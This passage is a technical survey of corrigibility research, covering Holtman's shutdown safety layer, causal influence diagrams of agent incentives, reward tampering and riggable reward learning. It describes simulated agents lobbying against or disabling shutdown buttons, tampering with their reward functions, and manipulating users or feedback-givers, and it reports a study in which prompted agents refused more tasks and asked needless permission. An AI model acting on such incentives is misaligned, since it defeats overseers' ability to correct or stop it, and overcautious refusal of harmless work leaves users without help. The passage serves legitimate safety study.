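The simulated agent knows exactly how its world works and calculates the best plan, so the simulation tests what a design gives the agent reason to do, without any effect from failures of learning. When Holtman tried the 2015 correction in the simulator, the agent still lobbied. It could predict the press with certainty, which made the expected value "given no press" undefined, like a division by zero. When both conditions on the press were left out, the correction counted the 9 petrol cars from the step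 before the press a second time, at +18 under the normal reward and −18 under the shutdown reward. This added a bonus of 36, and agents with enough lobbying power lobbied to collect it early.

### The two parts of the safety layer

The first part of Holtman's safety layer is the correction

f = V(N) − V(S).

V(N) is what an agent with the normal reward could earn from the present state onwards, and V(S) is the same quantity for an agent with the shutdown reward. If the factory ran forever, these would be 200 and 100 when the button was pressed, so the correction would be 100. With this correction, the agent stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power shown.

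Because the calculation starts from the state after the press, it also removes the reward for managing the news. Holtman simulated an agent that could make its usual 10 cars or gamble on making 20 or none, with an arm that would press the button if it lost. With the 2015 correction, the agent gambled even when its chance of winning was 30%. With Holtman's correction, it refused at 40%, was indifferent at 50% and gambled at 60%. When it gambled, it still built the arm, which came with the gamble and carried no penalty. Holtman counted this as a failure to meet the 2015 rule against causing a press.

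In general, the correction removes the incentive to influence the button, but not incentives to do so that come from another source, such as extra production. The agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so increased that step's car production by 1%, but did neither when it reduced production by 1%. Carey had found the same weakness in a naive version of indifference. Holtman proposed making tampering difficult. For example, a control centre could keep sending the agent signed permission to continue, and the agent would treat silence as a button press. Disabling this button would require stealing or cracking the centre's secret key.

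Like the 2015 version, this correction compensates for any fall in V(S), so the agent has no reason to maintain what it needs for shutdown. Before the press, the second part of the layer therefore subtracts 10,000 points in any step where V(S) is below a threshold. It also applies in the imagined future used to calculate V(N), so the timing of the press does not change the penalty.

This part implements a sixth requirement, which Holtman added to the five from 2015: the agent must maintain the sensors and machinery it needs to carry out at least a minimally successful shutdown. In one simulation, a process would destroy the agent's ability to build electric cars in step 10. The agent could prevent this in step 3, but it would then build one fewer car. It did so when it had both parts, but with the correction alone it did nothing and later stood idle.

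### What the proofs cover

In the 2015 model, the reward function is outside the world and nothing can alter it. Holtman placed it inside the world, so the agent or anything else might change it. The agent evaluates such a change as the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues does.

Holtman's correction gives the agent a reason to preserve its shutdown goal. Suppose again that carrying on is worth 10 and a proper shutdown is worth 2, and that a successor with an altered shutdown goal would behave in a way worth −50. The correction still adds 10 and subtracts the 2 that an unaltered agent would have earned, so altering the goal gives a total of −50 + 10 − 2 = −42. Leaving it alone gives 2 + 10 − 2 = 10. Holtman proved that this incentive exists whenever there is some chance of a button press, assuming that the altered agent would also satisfy the conditions of the main theorem.

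The main proof works backwards in time:

1. After the press, only the shutdown reward remains, so the agent acts exactly like one built with that reward alone.
2. At the moment of the press, the agent also receives the correction. Its size depends on the state the agent has already reached, and no available action can change it. The agent therefore still picks the best action for the shutdown reward, and its total from that point is V(S) + V(N) − V(S) = V(N).
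3. Before the press, every possible future that contains a press is therefore worth what it would be worth to an agent that kept its normal reward. The agent acts exactly like an agent with the normal reward plus the maintenance penalty.

The proof assumes that the agent can preserve its reward function and that doing so is among its best options. It also assumes that the reward calculations and the rest of the world do not depend on which reward function the agent stores.

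The theorem directly establishes two of the six requirements, that the agent shuts down after a press and that it otherwise does its normal job. The rules against causing or preventing a press depend on penalizing tampering. The maintenance requirement holds if the agent's world lets it avoid the penalty. For sub-agents, Holtman relied partly on simulations and partly on an argument that an agent unsure of its future tasks will want helpers it can redirect. That argument leaves gaps because the shutdown reward counts only finished cars. A sub-agent that makes petrol engines could keep running after the press without reducing the main agent's reward.

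Even an agent that satisfies all six requirements can be less cooperative than people want. In another paper from 2020, Holtman described one that still lobbies for other reasons. The design also wastes resources, because the agent invests as if production will continue. In one simulation, it spent the sixth step improving the petrol assembly line, which it never used again.

### Hostile universes

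Holtman limited the theorem to non-hostile universes and gave two examples of hostile ones. In the first, an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function, so no design can be corrigible. In the second, a cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refused 4 cars but accepted 6, and then began to lobby.

A penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function raised the price to about 5,000 cars. If the penalty is too large, the agent might spend heavily on protection against meteorites, and someone could extort cars from it with a barely credible threat to alter its reward function.

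Holtman found a subtler failure while trying to complete the proof. Suppose the agent can build a device that sabotages electric-car production if it detects an agent whose stored reward function contains only the shutdown reward. The real agent's function contains both rewards and the correction, so the device goes off only in the imagined world used to calculate V(S). If that calculation falls from 2 to −5, the correction rises from 8 to 15, while the real shutdown is still worth 2. The total becomes 17, which gives the agent a reason to bring the button press forward. Holtman called this virtual self-sabotage. The details of the imagined world can create this incentive even when the real world contains no enemy. A revised correction prevents the problem by keeping the same stored function in the imagined worlds and changing only how the agent evaluates that function.

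In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Holtman simplified the approach. The agent plans in an altered world model in which the button does nothing, then carries out the chosen action in the real world. Because pressing the button changes nothing in the model, the agent needs no compensation for it.

### Whether the agent can recognise the button

In an online exchange with Holtman, Alexander Turner objected that the 2019 paper assumes the agent can identify the button press in its model of the world. An agent such as AIXI might receive a 0 or 1 from the button, but Turner asked how a designer would make it distinguish worlds where people press the button from worlds where a rock falls on it. He expected this to be even harder for a system that learns its own, messier model. He also thought the paper had proved only a formal property that might match corrigible behaviour in some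 situations, which was less than its summary suggested.

Holtman replied that existing AI systems, including those with learned models, routinely recognise simple signals such as stop buttons, and that engineers can make this reliable by testing a system and then keeping it in similar conditions. Turner doubted that people would survive testing a sufficiently advanced agent, or could keep its surroundings from changing. Holtman advised against building a system that might rebuild its whole way of reasoning unless there was a major breakthrough. Holtman broadly accepted Turner's description of the proofs and said they were meant to reduce risk under stated conditions, not to guarantee safety.

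The reply works for a fixed signal in a familiar setting, and a rock that stops the agent by accident does little harm. But the proofs take the signal's meaning as given, so the reply does not solve the problem for an agent whose model changes so much that nothing in it corresponds to the old signal.

### Testing the successor example

Another critic, commenting on a later proposal for the shutdown problem, argued that Holtman's agent would build a successor that ignores the button. In the critic's example, the agent makes only one choice, at the start, between building a machine that makes one petrol car per step forever and building one that makes petrol cars until someone presses the button and then switches to electric cars. The critic claimed that an agent with only the correction would prefer the first machine, but was less sure about an agent that also had the maintenance penalty.

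Holtman's formulas settle the matter. Both machines earn the same before the press. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no end date, their values from the press onwards are as follows:

| | Ignores the button | Switches to electric |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown reward, V(S) | −20 | 10 |
| Normal reward, V(N) | 20 | 10 |
| Correction, V(N) − V(S) | 40 | 0 |
| Total after the press | 20 | 10 |

The critic is right about the correction alone. V(N) starts from a state in which someone has already pressed the button, so the obedient machine makes electric cars there too. The correction therefore doesn't compensate the agent for the lost petrol cars. This is consistent with the theorem, because an agent that cares only about the normal reward would also choose the disobedient machine.

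In Holtman's own sub-agent simulation, an agent with the correction alone was indifferent between a stoppable and an unstoppable assembly line. The stoppable line there stopped only on a signal from the main agent, whereas the critic's machine monitors the button directly. An agent with the normal reward would never send that signal, so making the line stoppable did not reduce the reward in the imagined future.

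Adding the maintenance penalty reverses the agent's choice. With Holtman's threshold of 5, the disobedient machine incurs the penalty in every step, because its V(S) is always −20. The obedient machine stops incurring it shortly before the press, when its V(S) rises above 5. The penalty of 10,000 points per step far outweighs the one extra point per step from petrol cars. The full safety layer therefore passes this test, but only if the designer sets the threshold between −20 and 10. Outside that range, the penalty is the same for both machines, and the agent again prefers the one that ignores the button.

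Taylor's formula requires no such threshold here. If the press would come just after the agent builds the machine, and q = 1/2, the disobedient machine is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−20) = 0, and the obedient one is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. An agent using causal indifference chooses the obedient machine because its calculation includes the value of what each machine would do after a press. Holtman's correction cancels that value out.

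## Reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram, 2019 to 2021

Checking whether Holtman's agent would build a machine that ignores the shutdown button requires putting numbers into his formulas. A causal influence diagram (CID) allows a rougher check without numbers. It is a graph of causes and effects with special nodes for the agent's decisions and its utility. Some incentives can exist only if the graph contains a certain kind of path. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used them to predict the behaviour of AI systems trained to optimise an objective.

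### A shutdown diagram

Suppose an agent can either leave its shutdown button alone or disable it, and someone may be planning to press it. The arrows in the diagram are:

- decision → working button → shutdown → utility
- plan to press → shutdown
- decision → utility, because disabling the button takes effort

A CID is a directed acyclic graph, so its arrows never lead back to where they started. It has decision nodes, utility nodes (which have no outgoing arrows), and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision is called an information link, and it means the agent knows the variable the arrow comes from when it decides. Any other arrow represents a direct causal influence. In this diagram, no arrow runs from the plan to the decision, so the agent doesn't know whether anyone intends to press the button.

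The graph doesn't show how strongly one variable affects another. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) adds this by giving every variable its own independent random input, and giving every variable except the decision a function that calculates its value from its direct causes and that input. The decision has no function until the agent chooses a policy. In this example, someone plans to press the button with probability 0.5. The agent shuts down if there is such a plan and the button works. Its utility is 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down, minus 1 if it disabled the button. Its expected utility is therefore 5 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it.

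### Four ways in which a variable can matter

A variable's value of information is the extra utility the agent could expect if it knew the variable before deciding. An agent that knew about the plan would disable the button only when necessary, which gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5. The plan's value of information is therefore 0.5. The concept does not apply to the working button or to shutdown, because they come after the decision.

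A variable's value of control is the extra utility the agent could expect if it could also choose how that variable behaves. If the agent could ensure that nobody planned to press the button, it would leave the button alone and earn 10, 1 more than before. Direct control of whether the button works, or of shutdown itself, would also be worth 1.

An agent has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy reacts to changes in that variable. An agent that cannot observe whether someone plans to press its shutdown button has no response incentive on that plan. Adding an arrow from the plan to the decision lets the agent observe the plan. The only optimal policy is then to disable the button exactly when someone plans to press it, so the agent has a response incentive. Everitt and colleagues noted that designers may want an agent to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button,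 so that it shuts down when asked. But a response incentive does not guarantee obedience, because this agent responds by disabling the button.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a way for its decision to affect its utility. The definition isolates the effect that passes through the variable. Let X_d be the value that variable X would take if the agent made decision d, and let U with the subscript X_d be the utility when X takes that value but the agent's actual decision stays the same. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is some d for which

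E[U_(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

given what the agent has observed. The optimal policy in the example is to disable the button, which is worth 9. Now suppose that the button works, as it would if the agent had left it alone, but the agent still pays for disabling it. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4. Since 4 differs from 9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the working button.

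| Variable | Value of information | Value of control | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, if hidden | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Plan, if observed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Working button | Does not apply | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shutdown | Does not apply | Yes | No | Yes |

An instrumental control incentive on the button doesn't mean that the agent will disable it. If disabling the button reduced the agent's utility by 6 instead of 1, the agent would leave it alone, because its expected utility would be 5 with the button working and 4 after disabling it. It would still have the incentive, because a broken button without that loss would raise its expected utility from 5 to 10. An agent that got more utility from being shut down would also have the incentive, but would keep the button working. The definition also leaves out side effects. Armstrong's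 indifferent agent might dismantle the button for raw materials, but it has no instrumental control incentive on the button, because its expected utility is the same whether or not the button works.

### The graphical criteria

The criteria for all of these concepts except the instrumental control incentive depend on whether one variable carries useful information about another. The test for this is d-separation, which looks at every path between the two variables, following arrows in either direction. Whether a path is open depends on what the agent already knows:

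- In a chain, A → B → C, or a fork, A ← B → C, knowing B blocks the path.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, the path is blocked unless the agent knows B or something that B causes.

Shutdown is a collider in the example because whether the button works and whether someone plans to press it both point to it. Knowing only that the button works tells us nothing about the plan. But if we also know that the agent is still running, we can infer that nobody was planning to press the button. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, in which case learning one gives no further information about the other. Otherwise, they are d-connected.

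Suppose a warning light comes on when someone plans to press the button, a log records the light, and the agent sees both. Once the agent has seen the light, the log adds no useful information. Such an observation is nonrequisite, meaning it is d-separated from every utility the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations produces the minimal reduction of the diagram. There is always an optimal policy that ignores those observations, so deleting the links never lowers the agent's maximum expected utility.

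Everitt and colleagues proved a criterion for each concept:

| Concept | The graph permits it for X if |
|---|---|
| Value of information | X would be a requisite observation if the agent could see it |
| Value of control | a directed path leads from X to utility in the minimal reduction |
| Response incentive | a directed path leads from X to the decision in the minimal reduction |
| Instrumental control incentive | a directed path leads from the decision through X to utility |

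Each criterion is sound and complete. Soundness means that if a graph fails the test, no model with that graph has the incentive, whatever its numerical values. Completeness means that if a graph passes, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. No test that uses only the graph could therefore be better, but a particular system whose graph passes may still lack the incentive.

The proof of soundness for instrumental control incentives considers two cases. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision cannot change X. If no directed path leads from X to utility, changing X cannot change utility. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no incentive. The proof of completeness uses a graph that has the full path and lets each variable along it copy the one before, so that utility equals the decision. An agent that can choose 0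 or 1 then chooses 1, and giving X the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0 would reduce utility to 0.

The result for value of information was harder to prove. A proof attempted in 1999 assumed that an observation is valuable whenever it is d-connected to utility. But an observation has no value if it changes how much utility the agent expects without changing its best choice. Everitt and colleagues repaired the proof by constructing a model in which the observation does change the best choice.

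### Predicting grades and recommending posts

Their first example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this hypothetical case, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The predictor's utility is its accuracy.

Gender is a nonrequisite observation, so the minimal reduction removes its link to the prediction. A path still leads from race through high school to the prediction, which permits a response incentive on race. Everitt and colleagues proved that such an incentive exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing a person's race would change some decisions. Hiding the high school from the predictor removes the path. Race has no value of information while the predictor can see the school.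 It can have value once the school is hidden, so the unfairness could return if another input turned out to correlate with race.

The second example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. It has a model of the user's original opinions. The posts influence the user's later opinions, which affect the clicks. The original opinions have value of control, but the system cannot change them. The later opinions lie on a path from the decision to utility, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate them, perhaps because emotional users are easier to predict.

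Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by the model of the user's original opinions. This removes the path through the influenced opinions, but the system still has reason to choose posts that the user would have liked originally. The predictions must exclude any effect of earlier posts on the user, which a designer could try to ensure by training the prediction model on posts offered one at a time.

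### How the definitions changed

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues had started with only two concepts. An agent has an observation incentive on a variable with positive value of information, and an intervention incentive on one with positive value of control. By this definition, the agent in the shutdown example has an intervention incentive on the plan, even though it cannot affect the plan.

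In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that these definitions overstate the incentives behind an agent's actual choices. Under the 2019 definition, a chess program has an intervention incentive on its opponent resigning at once, even if none of its moves can cause this. They introduced the response incentive and a control incentive limited to what the decision can influence. The 2021 paper renamed this control incentive the instrumental control incentive and kept value of information and value of control as separate concepts.

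The difference matters for a system that answers questions and earns reward for correct answers. Such a system might predict a company's bankruptcy and cause it by frightening investors. Armstrong had proposed a remedy in which a random draw decides whether people read the answer and the system earns nothing, or nobody reads it and the system earns reward for being right. Under the 2019 definition, the system still has an intervention incentive on the state of the world when nobody reads the answer. Under the later definition, it has no instrumental control incentive in either case, which better matches the remedy's purpose.

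Value of control, the older concept, is still useful when the diagram may be incomplete. Everitt and colleagues mentioned in 2019 that a particular sequence of moves can make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its reward. A designer whose diagram lacked that route would find no instrumental control incentive on the reward code, but would still find that the code has value of control and so needs protection.

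### Strength, rationality and repeated decisions

The criteria use only the arrows, so they give the same result whether the penalty for disabling the button is 1 or 6, although the agent behaves differently in the two cases. An arrow means only that one variable may affect another, so the criteria can also indicate incentives that a particular system doesn't have. The 2019 paper listed other limits. The method assumes a perfectly rational agent, and it handles situations badly if their causal structure depends on earlier events. An agent's incentives also depend on its beliefs, which may differ from the diagram.

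The main theorems cover a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy in an MDP. A diagram that represents the policy as one decision doesn't show the separate steps at which an agent might learn something or act on it.

In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) extended the theorem on value of information to diagrams with several decisions. A diagram is soluble if the agent can work out its best later decisions without knowing which rules it followed earlier. This holds for any agent that remembers all its past decisions and observations, and for some that forget. One applies the criterion by removing nonrequisite information links one at a time until none is left, since removing one can make another nonrequisite. Other researchers had proved the criterion sound in 2000, and van Merwijk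 and colleagues proved it complete.

Completeness is harder to prove with two decisions because the later one can make the earlier one unnecessary. For a single decision, the proof can let X be a coin toss and reward the agent for matching it. With two decisions, if the agent sees X again later, it can match X then, so seeing X the first time adds nothing to its reward. Van Merwijk and colleagues solved this by adding a second task. At the early decision, the agent chooses which bit of a hidden random string it will see later. At the later decision, it earns a point for correctly reporting the bit and its position, and another point if the reported position matches X. To be sure of the first point, the agent has to report the position it actually chose, so it has to match X at the early decision, which it cannot do reliably without seeing X then.

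Van Merwijk and colleagues applied the criterion to the model in which Milli and colleagues had studied obedience. The human's orders can have value of information at every step, which is consistent with the claim that the robot learns about its reward from those orders. The theorem doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions. They also left the other three concepts for later work, including the instrumental control incentive, which matters most for shutdown.

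### Several agents, and how to find them

*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) studies diagrams in which every decision and utility belongs to a particular agent. In its example, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a hiring algorithm has information only on whether the worker went. The diagram therefore has no arrow from the worker's temperament to the hiring decision. It needs one node for that decision, while a conventional game tree needs four.

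With several agents, each agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others. A common solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Hammond and colleagues showed how to exclude equilibria that depend on threats no agent would carry out, or that fail if agents make small mistakes. They also released software for the calculations. They hoped to extend the study of incentives to several agents, but did not define multi-agent versions of the four concepts. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) developed this work further.

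All these methods depend on someone drawing the right graph, and a plausible graph can be wrong. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of a learning system with two parts. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the other, the actor, acts on those predictions. If a modeller treats only the critic as an agent, its utility is the accuracy of its predictions, and the diagram contains no instrumental control incentive on the reward. Yet the system as a whole is plainly optimizing for reward.

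Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, proposed experiments to prevent such mistakes. They define agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse looking for cheese on an icy floor chooses left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by going right and 30% by going left. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left and let the mouse learn this, it will go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe became wider.

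The experiments also show which variables an agent values for their own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it found cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to changes in the ice, so it values its position only as a means. Kenton and colleagues proved that their algorithms recover the correct diagram, assuming among other things that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can change how each variable works in a way the agents can learn about. In the actor-critic system, the algorithms find two agents, so the single-agent criteria no longer apply. A simpler diagram that treats the whole system as one agent contains the expected incentive on reward. Under this definition, a reinforcement learning system together with its training process is an agent, but the fixed policy that training produces generally is not.

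Kenton and colleagues also found a flaw in the proposed remedy for content recommendation. Developers usually use past user data to train the model that predicts clicks. If users began to react differently to posts, that data would change, the predicted clicks would change, and the system would learn to recommend different posts. The system could still adapt to the way its posts influence people, even though the original diagram has no path through the influenced opinions. Kenton and colleagues concluded that graphical analysis is reliable only if the rule governing each variable, apart from the agent's own decisions, does not depend on the rules governing other variables. This is a serious restriction for machine learning, where developers often train one part of a system on data that another part has influenced.

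### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had language models draw diagrams of their own tasks. Before acting, the model lists its possible decisions, its aims and the outside factors that matter, and connects them with arrows. Software checks the diagram for errors such as loops and adds a written version to the prompt. The model can revise the diagram as it works.

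On a test of harmful coding tasks, GPT-4o refused 18% of the tasks with an ordinary prompt, 31% with a prompt about safety and 47% with the diagram. It completed 70%, 54% and 42% of them, respectively. The gains over existing safety prompts were smaller on a test of openly harmful requests. In a test of phone-control agents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed up to 14% fewer harmless tasks with the diagram, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages. Hahm and colleagues used the diagram as a structured prompt for thinking about consequences, and did not apply the criteria to analyse the models' incentives. The diagram's quality depended on what the model already knew.

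*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses CIDs to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) extended SCIMs for use in economics. Their models can restrict the available decisions and leave some inputs open so that one model can be connected to another. In their simplest example, a consumer decides how much to spend over two periods. The savings left after the first period connect two smaller models, which can be solved in reverse order. A repeating version lets the discount factor vary and can include memory formation and the effort of thinking. It could therefore represent agents with limited memory or attention, whereas the 2021 theorems assume perfectly rational agents. Benthall and Lujan have so far defined these models only for a single agent.

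## Diagrams applied to shutdown, reward tampering and manipulation, 2019 to 2022

Causal diagrams are more useful for comparing whole designs that their inventors described in different terms than for analysing a single shutdown button, where a short calculation would show nearly as much. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew causal diagrams of the main proposals for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can exceed people at a wide range of tasks, in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*.

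Two of these proposals look much alike. In reward modelling, people give feedback on what an agent has done, and a model trained on that feedback issues the rewards. In CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, the agent watches what a person does and infers the reward from it. The diagrams differ in how people's preferences reach the reward:

- reward modelling: preferences → feedback → reward
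- CIRL: preferences → reward

In reward modelling, the agent's behaviour influences the feedback, so the diagram has a path from the agent's decision through the feedback to its reward. The agent may therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the feedback, which could mean deceiving the people who provide it. A CIRL agent cannot change what counts as reward by misleading a person, because the person's actions are only evidence of what counts as reward. It may still have an incentive to influence those actions, since they change the world. It also never sees its rewards, and may finish a task without knowing how well it did.

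How these diagrams are read depends on which parts of the world the modeller represents as separate nodes. The usual diagram of an MDP has one node for the whole state at each step. If that state includes the computer that stores the reward function, the diagram is accurate but has no separate path for tampering with the computer. Splitting the state node in two, giving the computer its own node, shows this path.

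A diagram can also miss the feature that makes a design safe. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Holtman drew one for an agent with an indifference-based safety layer and found that the same diagram fitted the agent equally well without the layer. Indifference methods work by balancing the sizes of rewards, which a diagram's arrows do not show. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, he reported that these methods were much harder to draw than expected.

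### Tampering with the reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019; revised in *Synthese*, 2021) separates the reward function from the rest of the world and examines when an agent has reason to interfere with it. An agent tampers with its reward function if it improperly changes the program that calculates its reward, or the feedback that trains this program. It tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program alone but feeds it false information, like a self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) connects tampering to shutdown, because an agent that might one day control its own reward would lose that prospect if someone turned it off. The agent therefore has a reason to stay on even before it tampers with anything.

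In the running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

(diamond weight × diamonds in the area) + (rock weight × rocks in the area),

where each weight is +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but the function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects both weights. The agent can also flip the weights itself by stepping on two other squares.

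The proposed remedy is for the agent to judge every future state by its current reward function, as Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested for programs that rewrite their own code. The design has two versions, which match the "realistic" and "ignorant" agents of 2016. The realistic version foresees how a change to the reward function would alter its later actions, and the ignorant version does not.

| Design | Standard for judging future states | Behaviour in the example |
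|---|---|---|
| Standard | The function in force at the time | Sets both weights to +1 and collects everything |
| Current function, foresees changes | Today's function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignores changes | Today's function | Crosses the user's square and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | The user's preferences, inferred from evidence | Visits the user, then collects diamonds |
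| Counterfactual | The function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy | Collects diamonds |

Suppose the agent can deliver either two rocks, worth 2 per step under its initial reward function, or one diamond, worth −1. An agent that foresees the correction expects 2 per step if it avoids it and −1 if it doesn't, so it walks around the user. An agent that ignores the correction expects 2 either way, so it takes the direct route across the user's square.

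Everitt and colleagues presented these results as claims rather than theorems, and based them on diagrams. In the diagram for the agent that foresees changes to its reward function, a path leads from its current action through the next reward function to its next action, and then to a state that the current function evaluates. The diagram for the agent that ignores changes has no such path. This rules out an incentive to change the reward function only if the function affects the world solely through the agent's actions, and if rewards depend on states and not on later versions of the function. If people can read the function, for example, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

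### What this means for accepting correction

The agent that ignores changes to its reward function does not resist correction, but it also has no reason to protect the function from accidents. A designer has to decide whether it matters more that the agent protects the function or that people can change it. The agent also does not prepare for corrections, so it may spend hours bringing in rocks and then have to take them out again when it is corrected.

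The agent accepts only corrections that edit its reward function. Cutting the power changes the state of the world, and if the agent's model predicts this, its current reward function will count the lost rocks as a loss. The agent could then have a reason to protect its power supply.

Agents that learn the user's preferences can plan for corrections, but they may dismiss a real one. A direct learner relies on the designer's assumptions about how feedback relates to preferences, which it can't check because it never observes the true reward. If the assumptions are wrong, it may treat a sound correction as uninformative, which is the failure Carey had described. A counterfactual agent may ignore any correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy. That could include corrections prompted by the agent's own misbehaviour, when people most need them to work.

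Everitt and colleagues suggested combining the designs. The agent would learn what the user wants, but would ignore the possibility that the learning process itself might change. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a process that always returned the current function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

An agent can still fool a sound reward function. In another version of the example, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. Everitt and colleagues adopted Hibbard's proposal to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image, because an agent that put up the pictures can know that there are no diamonds behind them. The reward function must then interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If retraining changed the agent's encoding of "90% sure of state 1" from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), the same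 function would encourage the opposite behaviour.

Some experimental evidence supports using the current reward function. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter simulated a version of the example that initially rewarded diamonds. A standard learning agent soon changed the rule to reward the more numerous rocks, while an agent that used the current reward function kept collecting diamonds.

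Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski developed a more practical training method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026). When an agent receives an unexpected reward, the software trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies by the agent's present estimate of value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four gridworlds, including rocks and diamonds, and three simulated robot tasks, the resulting agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The method needs initial data without any reward hacking, and Opryshko and colleagues warned that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences. The check could also reject a legitimate correction, since it rejects tampering for conflicting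 with the agent's present values and a correction may conflict with them too.

### Steering what the agent learns

An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may influence what goal it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) compared this to a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. In their example, success as a banker earns a reward of 10 and success as a doctor earns 1.

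A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change which reward function it should expect to learn. For example, a child might choose a career by asking one parent. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable because the child determines the answer by choosing whom to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the choice of parent doesn't change the odds and the process is unriggable. But that choice still changes the answer whenever the parents would disagree. The process is uninfluenceable if the answer depends only on facts about the world, as when the parents always agree.

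Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Every unriggable process also has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. The distinction still matters in practice. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can arrange beforehand to earn reward when its opponent wins. White and black remain equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will choose to be rewarded for its opponent's wins because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

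Riggable processes can also lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the parents would disagree and asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father yields only 1, even though asking her is worse by both standards. Armstrong and colleagues proved that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy accept a guaranteed loss of this kind.

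They also ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each set of possible answers in a small gridworld where each step costs 0.1. They compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. Scored by her answer, the best policies earned:

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Standard | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it can predict her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
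| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The most worrying case for correction is when both parents would say "doctor". The agent can predict their answer, and it avoids them because it can still count half the value of the money until it asks.

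Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged a drawback of the counterfactual fix. A learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance to make the process uninfluenceable.

### Excluding effects on delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extended these remedies to anything that an agent should not use as a means to an end. They call a part of the world's state "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Examples include a person's political beliefs and the program that calculates an agent's reward.

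Let Z be the delicate state, and let Z₀ be the way it would develop if the agent took some default action. The agent then values an action a at

U(a, Z₀),

the utility it would get if it took action a but Z developed as it would have by default. All other effects of the action count as usual. The designer can estimate Z₀ by simulating a trusted policy, by using a rule for how Z normally changes, or by assuming that Z stays as it is.

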